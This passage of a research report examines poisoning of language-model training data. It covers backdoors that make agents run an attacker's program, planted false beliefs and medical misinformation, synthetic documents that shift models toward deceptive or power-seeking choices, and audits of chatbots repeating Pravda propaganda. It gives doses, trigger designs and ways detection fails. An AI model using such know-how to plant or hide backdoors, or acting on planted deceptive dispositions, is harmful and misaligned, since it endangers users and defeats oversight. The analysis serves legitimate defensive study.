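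A real developer would seldom know which behavior to train against, so this test probably overstates how well post-training protects a model. Other evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues review earlier work in which backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, planted during pretraining, survived fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion weights, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Backdoors that Anthropic's researchers planted in Claude models by fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in the larger models.

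### From 13 billion weights to a commercial model

Souly and colleagues tested training runs that varied in size by a factor of about 20, or about 40 including the runs on half the usual amount of text. Olmo 3's training run was about 23 times longer than their longest standard run, and the text corpus for GPT-6 Astra is larger still. The number of documents needed to plant a trigger may stay near 250 at these larger sizes, but this is an extrapolation.

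They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. An outside attacker would have to get the documents through crawling and filtering, and quality filters are meant to remove text like several hundred random tokens. The success rates that Graf and colleagues measured for ordinary-looking comments would probably not apply to such documents.

A model that prints gibberish is a nuisance that users would notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes pipeline poisoning more plausible, but argues that it does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also write that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

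### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. By poisoning only the pretraining data, they tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered the trigger. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands on its user's computer.

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. Poison made up 0.1% of the text. Each model then went through clean post-training, which ended with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

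The study used two types of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a family of ordinary file paths that might already exist on a particular company's computers, so the attacker would not need to do anything after pretraining. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the malicious command.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary path, at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary path, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
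|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt figure makes the attack look more effective than it is, but an agent that works all day for many users does give an attacker many chances. Results also varied a lot between identical runs, from 24% to 84% across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model with the ordinary path.

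Agents trained on clean text never issued the command. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored about as well as clean agents on general tests. The ordinary-path trigger also worked with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text, so the models had learned the general pattern.

Poisoned documents that described the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitations of an agent's conversation. In the 4-billion-weight model with the ordinary-path trigger, the imitation conversations reached only 3.2% on the 32-attempt measure. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model something like a belief, which clean post-training doesn't correct. Prose is also harder to filter out, because it looks less suspicious than a transcript.

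The backdoor was often hard to detect in the base models. In the largest one, the ordinary-path trigger scored 30.2% on average before fine-tuning and 92.0% after, probably because fine-tuning taught the model the format agents use to issue commands. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have concluded that the poisoning had mostly failed.

These results used a great deal of poisoned text. At 0.1%, the attacker supplies 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents at the length the paper's figures imply. When the researchers trained the largest model with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent given the rare string issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that made all of Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. About the same amount of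 planted text was therefore enough for the simple behaviour but achieved very little with the complex one.

The experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for agents, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. In a run as long as Olmo 3's, matching the 0.1% dose would take about 500,000 poisoned documents if the number matters and about 30 million if the share does. Larger models were more vulnerable within the range tested, and Hu and colleagues expect the trend to continue. Their largest model is smaller than the 13-billion-weight one in the earlier experiment. Two researchers, Carlini and Rando, worked on both studies.

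### Does theory explain a constant number?

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers an explanation based on a model small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that learns to sort points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, shifts them by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength.

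If the neuron can only separate the classes with a straight boundary, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate is proportional to 1/π^(1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also learn a new feature, it develops a detector for the trigger. The strength needed is then proportional to 1/π^(1/4), so a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger only about three times as strong. Experiments on artificial data and three sets of small images matched both predictions.

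Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the finding by Souly and colleagues. It helps explain why very small shares of poison can work. However, their equations depend on the share of poison, not the number of examples, and a trigger of fixed strength still needs a fixed share. The theory therefore doesn't show why 250 documents work equally well among 12 billion tokens and 260 billion.

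Another theory concerns general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of poison grew. The decline roughly followed a power law, *C* × (share)^*a*, where *a* was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. The researchers tested no triggers and used larger shares of poison than backdoor attacks need. The damage they studied is closer to what Poison Fountain's makers hope to achieve.

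### Triggers that never appear in the data

Searching a corpus for repeated odd phrases may not reveal a backdoor. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that a model can learn a secret prompt and its response even though neither appears in the training text. They used a trained model to design passages that would change its weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. They then added these passages to the training data for new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights.

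Planting the secret in less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to make it detectable with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵, so a model trained without the planted passages would almost never match the secret this well by chance. A token counted as a match if it was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The p-value measures how certain the detection is, not how often the model gives the secret answer.

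The method was meant as a defense, to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it. It assumes that the owner knows the target model's architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Outsiders know neither for certain for closed models, and developers' choices differ, so the method is a poor way to affect many developers' models at once. It does show that a search that finds nothing cannot rule out a backdoor.

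### Watching what the model does

Because neither ordinary tests nor corpus searches are reliable, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger was, the agent has to issue the harmful command, and a separate program can block it or ask a person to confirm. The developer can also run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions.

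*SilentCall* describes a chain of detectors for hidden tool calls. In a test on 10,007 cases, the chain caught every attack and raised false alarms on 1.73% of the harmless cases. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms. The checks took about half a second per call on average.

This defence suits agents better than chatbots, because a command is easier to judge than a sentence. It would not catch a planted preference or false claim. Rewriting web pages before training removed most trigger phrases in Graf and colleagues' tests, but it is much less useful against a rule written in ordinary words, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the rule.

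## Planting false beliefs and dispositions

A hidden trigger affects only people whose input happens to contain it. Someone who wants to influence ordinary users has to plant something that works without one, such as a false belief. If a model had absorbed the claim that California is larger than Texas, anyone who asked it to compare the two states might get the wrong answer. ("Belief" is shorthand here for the answer a model tends to give.)

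A disposition is broader than a false belief. It is a general tendency, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown, that can appear in conversations about subjects the planted text never mentioned.

### Four attacks followed through post-training

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes the first attempt to poison pretraining data and then check which effects remained after post-training. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. Every model then went through fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They tested four poisoning aims, each in separate models.

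| Aim | Needs a trigger? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer with gibberish | Yes | Survived; up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Make it repeat its confidential instructions | Yes | Survived, most clearly in models above 1 billion weights |
| Make it obey harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Make it favour one side of a comparison | No | Survived |

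Hu and colleagues cite this work as showing that planted behaviours survive post-training, but one of the four did not. That attack tried to make models comply with harmful requests, which safety training teaches them to refuse. The poisoned models still often became incoherent when the trigger appeared. The original researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn the full pattern, and that more capable ones might.

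The fourth attack planted false beliefs and preferences. It covered 100 comparisons, half between rival products and half between facts. The planted factual answers were always wrong (for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest). The researchers wrote 50 questions for each comparison, trained on 40 and tested on the other 10. They counted a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite, however small the difference.

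The study's best-known figure, that poisoning 0.001% of the data is enough, applies only to the gibberish attack. The researchers did not try smaller doses for the other attacks. To plant beliefs, they used 100 million tokens, about a million for each comparison. Each comparison therefore used more than twice as much text as the 250 documents that planted a trigger in the later experiment.

They thought an outsider could poison 0.1% of the training data, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source corpus and an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, or almost 0.3% of the corpus. But Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only about 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's final mix, so an attacker who rewrote every article would still not reach 0.1%.

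### Wrong answers and wrong decisions

A model that gives a false answer when asked directly may not rely on it elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight existing models on text that included 1,000 false statements for each country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained matching models on the same text with the true capitals.

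In direct tests, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. The researchers then used the models in a guessing game with eight cities on a board. Without seeing the board, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four cities. A fixed rule then picked the city that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matching models.

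The game also revealed damage that counting only picks of the false capital would miss. With Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion weights), correct picks fell by 26.4 points, but picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3. The other lost picks went to cities in neither version of the claim, probably because the model's answers fitted Paris on some questions and Berlin on others.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Actually, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model from Alibaba on 100 passages from the posts, mixed with other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

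The model asserted arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, although most of the prompts never mentioned arson. It did so in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The sample is small, and the count varied from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three training runs. The model often repeated the claim of arrests without the number 183. Misleading wording also led to the arrest claim when the training text gave the correct figure of 24, so a tester who checked only the number could conclude that the model was sound.

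### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

In a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Oermann and colleagues at New York University generated 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours and put some of them into the Pile, EleutherAI's open corpus. The articles covered subjects including general medicine and neurosurgery, according to TechSpot. One reported a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

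In the test that attracted most attention, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to the researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The rise is small whether 4.8% means percentage points or a proportion of the original rate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, so ordinary patients' questions might have produced fewer.

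The researchers altered a copy of the Pile, and nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4, so the result does not show that a commercial chatbot had absorbed the articles. NYU Langone, the hospital where Oermann works, nevertheless names GPT-4 and Llama 2 among the targets.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard tests. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that developers and hospitals cannot rely mainly on benchmark scores to judge a model's safety, and recommends testing for misinformation directly.

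Alber, Oermann and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though nearly a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. It works on any model because it examines only the output. It cannot assess claims about things missing from the database, and few subjects have a database as thorough as medicine's.

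A campaign of this kind could readily produce enough articles, but getting them into the corpus would be harder. If the share of poison matters, matching the dose in Olmo 3 would take about 59 million tokens, or 118,000 articles, less than the researchers generated in a day. About 5% of ordinary pages pass the Olmo filters. If the poisoned pages passed at the same rate, someone would have to publish about 2.4 million of them and get crawlers to collect them.

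### Why true text should dilute a false belief

If a corpus contains *F* passages that give a false answer to a question and *T* passages that give the true one, a model that simply reproduced those frequencies would follow this rule:

*chance of the false answer = F / (F + T)*

If *F* is 250 and *T* is 10,000, the chance is about 2.4%. If the developer collects 20 times as much ordinary text, *T* grows to 200,000 and the chance falls to about 0.12%. The attacker would then have to plant 20 times as many passages to bring it back to about 2.4%.

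For a trigger, *T* is the number of clean passages that contain the phrase, so it stays close to zero no matter how large the corpus gets. The formula gives a chance near 100% in both corpora.

Real models don't follow frequencies exactly, but *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in a corpus strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, and that this relationship emerges early in training.

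*Layer of Truth* is the most direct test of dilution. The researchers continued training models of up to 7 billion weights on text containing only true and false statements about 52 subjects, in varying proportions.

| Share of the statements that were false | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, at most about 64% |

True statements clearly protected the models. At 10%, the result is close to what the formula predicts. At higher shares it is lower, partly because between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version. (The abstract claims that over 55% of answers flipped when half or more of the statements were false, but at exactly half the measured figure is about 30%.)

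Truth often has another advantage, because wrong answers vary. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, and this variety may be part of the reason. If half the passages give the right answer and the other half divide equally among *N* wrong answers, each wrong answer has a probability of only 0.5/*N*. With five wrong answers, the right one is five times as likely as any of them. But a campaign repeats the same falsehood, so *N* is 1 and the advantage disappears.

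Some evidence seems to contradict the dilution argument. The capital of France must be among the best-documented facts on the web, yet 1,000 false statements were enough to overturn it in direct tests. In the *Layer of Truth* experiments, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, although dilution should protect common facts more.

Both experiments continued the training of finished models, which probably explains the conflict. The models had seen the true statements long before, so the false ones competed only with other new text. Training a new model from scratch mixes old and new pages, so a campaign has to compete with everything written earlier on the subject. It faces less competition when a developer updates an existing model with recent pages.

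The medical result is harder to explain away, because vaccines are a well-covered subject and the false articles were a tiny part of the corpus. Dilution evidently doesn't remove the whole effect at that scale. Nobody has run the decisive experiment, which would train models from scratch with a fixed number of false documents and vary only the amount of true text about the same subject. Where no true text about a subject exists, the formula implies no protection.

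Planting more text also has diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, on documents on 40 false facts. The belief rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500.

### Moving a disposition

The clearest evidence that pretraining text can change a model's general tendencies concerns how models expect AI systems to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a midtraining stage. They left one model's data unchanged, removed most discussion of AI from another's, and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the data of two more. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and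 film plots, described AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

To measure the result, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of a language model, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The "misaligned" action was always one that would help an AI pursue its own aims, for example by deceiving people or gaining power. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the other 1,503 aside to test whether any change carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

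| Base model | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the bad examples added only six points in the scenarios they covered and nothing in others.

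All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text, so post-training had not erased the difference. But the model trained on bad examples ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that models which have seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train to avoid it.

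Adding about 500 million tokens of the documents only near the end of base-model training shifted the base models more than spreading ten times as many throughout training. Some of the models given bad examples late also stayed worse after post-training.

These models were small, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition. The scenarios asked the models to choose between two written options, and a model with tools might act differently.

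### Could an outsider write that much?

Each set of synthetic documents contained about 5.5 billion tokens in 7.5 million documents. One per cent of Olmo 3's training run would be 59 billion tokens, or about 80 million documents of that length. That is roughly 25 times what Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute to the final mix. Neither those sources nor the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied could supply that much text.

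An attacker could use language models to write 80 million documents, but would also have to publish them, get them crawled and get them past the filters. If the filters kept one page in ten, the campaign would need 800 million pages, more than a third as many as Common Crawl collected in December 2025.

If the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data, the task is much smaller. The 500 million late tokens amount to fewer than 700,000 documents. However, an outsider can't choose when a model trains on a page. The developer chooses the text used near the end of training, usually with more care. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough for larger models.

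Ordinary writing about AI seems more likely than any campaign to give many developers' models the same disposition. A filter for this discussion flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and removing the flagged text cut misaligned choices by 14 points in the covered scenarios, more than twice the change that the planted bad examples caused. Nobody coordinated that writing, and developers who train on the open web collect much of the same material.

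### What testers would notice

The doses below come from different experiments on models of different sizes, so they show only the order of magnitude.

| | Triggered behaviour | False belief | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that had an effect | About 420,000 tokens for gibberish | 1 million tokens on vaccines; 100 million for 100 comparisons | 500 million tokens late in training; 5.5 billion throughout |
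| Does more clean text raise the dose needed? | Hardly | Probably, if it covers the same subject | Unknown |
| After post-training | Gibberish survives; harmful answers mostly don't | Survives at 0.1% of the data; small brand preferences mostly fade | Good tendencies survive; bad ones did so only when added late |
| In ordinary tests | Invisible without the trigger | Visible only in questions on the subject | Visible in tests of that tendency |

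General benchmarks are a poor way to find a false belief. Tian and Rizoiu tested one of their poisoned models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. It scored 4.39 points lower than the original model, but only 0.31 points lower than a model trained on the true capitals. Nearly all the loss came from the extra training, and the 0.31-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

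A disposition is easier to measure than a false belief, because hundreds of unrelated questions can reveal it, but its source is harder to trace. A developer who found that a model made misaligned choices 34% of the time would have no unpoisoned copy to compare it with, and could reasonably blame post-training.

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* suggests that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones last to the end of training. Developers could also plant invented facts about fictional places to measure how much text it takes to plant a false belief in a full-sized model. Because no true text would contradict these facts, developers would also have to plant some contradictions.

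## The Pravda network in chatbot answers

Researchers who poison a model in a laboratory choose exactly what text it trains on, but a propagandist can only publish text and wait for somebody to collect it. The campaign that has attracted most attention is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of websites that publishes pro-Kremlin articles in dozens of languages. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* credits the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, with naming the network's apparent strategy "LLM grooming", which means publishing content in bulk to get language models to repeat it.

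Auditors have repeatedly found chatbots passing on the Pravda network's claims. Most of their evidence concerns pages the chatbots looked up while answering, so it does not show that any model learned the claims in training.

### Millions of articles, few readers

Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner is Yevhen Shevchenko, a web developer who, according to ITC.ua, once worked for a company that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government. The Czech site Volný reports that 41 new domains went online between April and December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also reports that the EU sanctioned Shevchenko in July 2025.

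The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the Pravda network has 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* reports that it covers at least 46 languages.

The usual estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, comes from the American Sunlight Project. Baltic Sentinel reports that the group found at least 20,000 articles in 48 hours. That rate would produce about 3.65 million in a year, so the annual figure looks like a projection from a short sample. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counted more than 3.7 million articles in total, though it left out the sites named after Ukrainian cities. The sites it covered therefore probably published well under 3.6 million articles in 2024.

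Publication may also have slowed. Journalists at NDR, a German public broadcaster, found more than 800,000 articles in the German edition over three years, or roughly 730 a day. In June 2026 the average was 100 a day.

The Pravda network publishes little original material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as an aggregator of Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NDR found that 80% of the German edition's sources were Telegram channels, including the state broadcaster RT and accounts with names such as "Lame Duck". OpenAI has since reported that a user in a Russian influence campaign used ChatGPT to make a logo for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente (German for "lame duck"), which may be the same channel.

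The Decoder reports that most of the sites have fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. The German articles contain fake photographs and translation errors, which an editor trying to attract human readers would presumably have corrected.

### What is known of the intent

The clearest statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016 and became a propagandist there. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Volný cites an exile research group that thinks Dougan probably contributes to the Pravda network's influence on AI systems, but the network's known operator is Shevchenko.

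Researchers infer Pravda's aim from its huge output and tiny readership. The inference is reasonable, but an operator who wanted to fill search results or who was paid by the article could produce the same pattern. Shevchenko's background in web development and search optimisation would suit any of these aims.

### Leaked plans for copied encyclopedias

Another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency (SDA), did put such an aim in writing. The US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned the Moscow company for spreading Kremlin disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked SDA files that Bloomberg obtained, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. The files contain plans to influence search engines and AI chatbots through news outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites modelled on Wikipedia.

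One proposal, from April 2026, before Armenia's 7 June election, was for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia. Editors would track which pages were most read and add pro-Russian material to them, including false claims that a leading politician had committed crimes. The planners expected 5,000 visitors a day within three months and wanted to host the site in Turkey to hide its origin.

A German project was further along. A planning document from January 2026 put it at 200,000 pages, with monthly targets of 100 edited articles and six AI platforms "trained". Baker and Bengani do not report what the planners meant by training a platform. Unless the developer lets customers fine-tune a commercial model, an outsider can only supply text for it to collect or look up. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026), a German radio report on leaked documents, gives a similar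 total of more than 200,000 pages but says the organisation planned to add 500 a month.

Most of the files carry no SDA logo. European officials and researchers judged them genuine from their content and style. The reporters used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. They also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, registered in January. One page, on the Armenian diaspora, copied the Russian Wikipedia but omitted the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The hosting provider suspended all three sites on 9 June.

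This is good evidence of a plan and some construction, but not of any effect on a chatbot. A copied encyclopedia also can't enter Wikipedia's own dumps, so its pages would have to reach developers through an ordinary crawl or a search engine, where they would compete with the real articles. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that such copies could last without many editors to keep them up to date.

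### The audit behind the 33% figure

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI and Grok, repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. This is the most often quoted number about Pravda, and it comes from Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025.

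The published percentages fit 450 answers, which would mean each chatbot was asked three questions about each claim. If so, 151 answers repeated a claim, 217 debunked one and 82 did neither.

Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda pages directly. Baltic Sentinel reports 56 citations, so at most one answer in eight cited the network. Some of the citations were in answers that debunked the claim, since The Decoder mentions correct answers that linked to misleading pages. With 56 citations in total, at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim contained no link to the network. In those answers, the chatbots may have found the claim on the sites that Pravda copies from, or accepted what the question implied.

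The audit does not support NewsGuard's broader statement that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The figure is an estimate of how many articles the network published. The audit tested 15 claims, and nobody traced the remaining articles to a chatbot's answer.

NewsGuard did not publish separate scores for the ten chatbots. Its analyst Isis Blachez told Mind Matters that the study does not "name names".

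NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a January 2026 test of 11 chatbots, the original ten services plus DeepSeek, which repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. Some later coverage treats this as a retest, but the ten claims came from topics in the news generally, not from Pravda, so the fall from 33% to 28% does not measure whether chatbots had become better at resisting the network. La Nación's *El Kremlin estaría "entrenando" indirectamente a herramientas de IA* reports that some chatbots had improved while others had not. It gives the example of chatbots confirming a false story that Armenia's prime minister was trying to sell gold from the Amulsar mine to Turkish companies at a discount.

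### Later audits

In NDR's own test, chatbots cited Pravda in only 2 of 30 queries, or 7%. This is much lower than the 33%, but that figure covers repeated claims, with or without a link, whereas NDR counted citations. With so few queries, the true citation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, a range that includes NewsGuard's one in eight, so the two results do not conflict.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021 as a sham human rights organisation, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports that researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and questioned models from OpenAI, Anthropic,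 Google, xAI and Mistral about them in English, French and German. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the findings, gives the total as 3,000 answers, which would be four for each combination of claim, model and language.

Also in July, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false claims that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an answer counted as a debunk only if it began correctly, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

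| Audit | Tested on | Repeated or supported the claim | Rejected it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims spread by Pravda | 33.5% | 48.2% | 18.2% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims by one sanctioned group | 16.6% | 52% | 30.9% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 claims spread by three governments | About 25%, including muddled answers | About 75% | Counted as failures |

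The 30.9% in the Demos row are answers that discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source. These answers are not endorsements, but they are not harmless either.

The rows do not form a trend. Demos chose claims that co-author Carl Miller called "lurid", such as the claim that Ukraine was using soldiers' corpses in meat products. These should be easier for a model to reject than a plausible story about a politician's villa. Demos also used small models, some of them old. One of them, GPT-4.1 Mini, cited an article by the foundation as evidence for the corpse story.

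Unlike the other audits, NPR's also tested ordinary search engines, checking whether the first page offered at least one relevant result that did not repeat the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines did on this test, and cited state-aligned sites at broadly similar rates. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, mainly because of poor results from Microsoft's Bing.

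### Differences between developers

All five models in the Demos test cited the sanctioned foundation favourably at least once, and six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated the same false story about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Models from rival developers that search the same web can therefore make the same mistake at the same time.

The closest match is in the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large did so in 71%, a difference of about one answer. These rates are so high partly because the questions were about topics with little mainstream coverage.

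Developers also choose search sources differently, which should make their errors less alike. TVN24's *Chatboty pod lupą. Claude miał podawać rosyjskie fake newsy* reports on how ADI, a Berlin research institute, analyzed chatbots' news searches. ChatGPT relied mainly on journalistic sources, while about half of the sources Claude and Gemini used were journalistic. Claude sometimes drew on Pravda domains. For German queries, ChatGPT cited the newspaper *Die Welt* nearly five times as often as the next most cited source. The newspaper's owner, Axel Springer, has a partnership with OpenAI.

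Volný describes a test in which the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered correctly 86% to 95% of the time and never openly endorsed propaganda, though they sometimes presented established facts as one side of a dispute. China's DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but adopted Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29%).

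Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. In one case it generated an accurate answer about the Bucha massacre, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could read it. The refusal appears to come from a rule the developer added on top of the model, since the model could evidently still produce the facts. An auditor who counted only wrong answers would have grouped this refusal with the effects of planted text.

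### What a leading question measures

NPR asked about each claim twice, once neutrally ("did this happen?") and once as if it were true ("why did this happen?"). For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in June 2026, the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot pointed out that the premise was false.

Nukta reports that NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six treated the Pravda network's claim that he had done so as fact. According to United24 Media, four chatbots repeated another of the network's claims even when the question was neutral.

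A leading question probably raises the failure rate because chatbots tend to go along with a user's assumptions, and the wording may also steer the search towards pages that share them. The answer can then be wrong even if every page the developer trained on was accurate.

Some answers contain both an error and a warning. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk. Google argues that many "failed" answers gave users useful context and links.

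Google also called the test questions "rare", which is a fair objection to reading the rates as the chance that an ordinary answer contains propaganda. That chance is

*share of answers affected = share of questions about planted claims × share of those answers that repeat the claim*

If one question in 10,000 concerned such a claim, a 33% repetition rate would affect about one answer in 30,000. The one in 10,000 is only an illustration, because the developers have not published the real share. The audits measure the repetition rate, which is what matters to someone who has just come across such a claim and asks a chatbot to check it.

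### Search results or learned text

Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) changed this to say that articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy also describes the content as entering training data. NewsGuard had examined only the chatbots' answers, and a citation to a web page is a sign that the system looked the page up.

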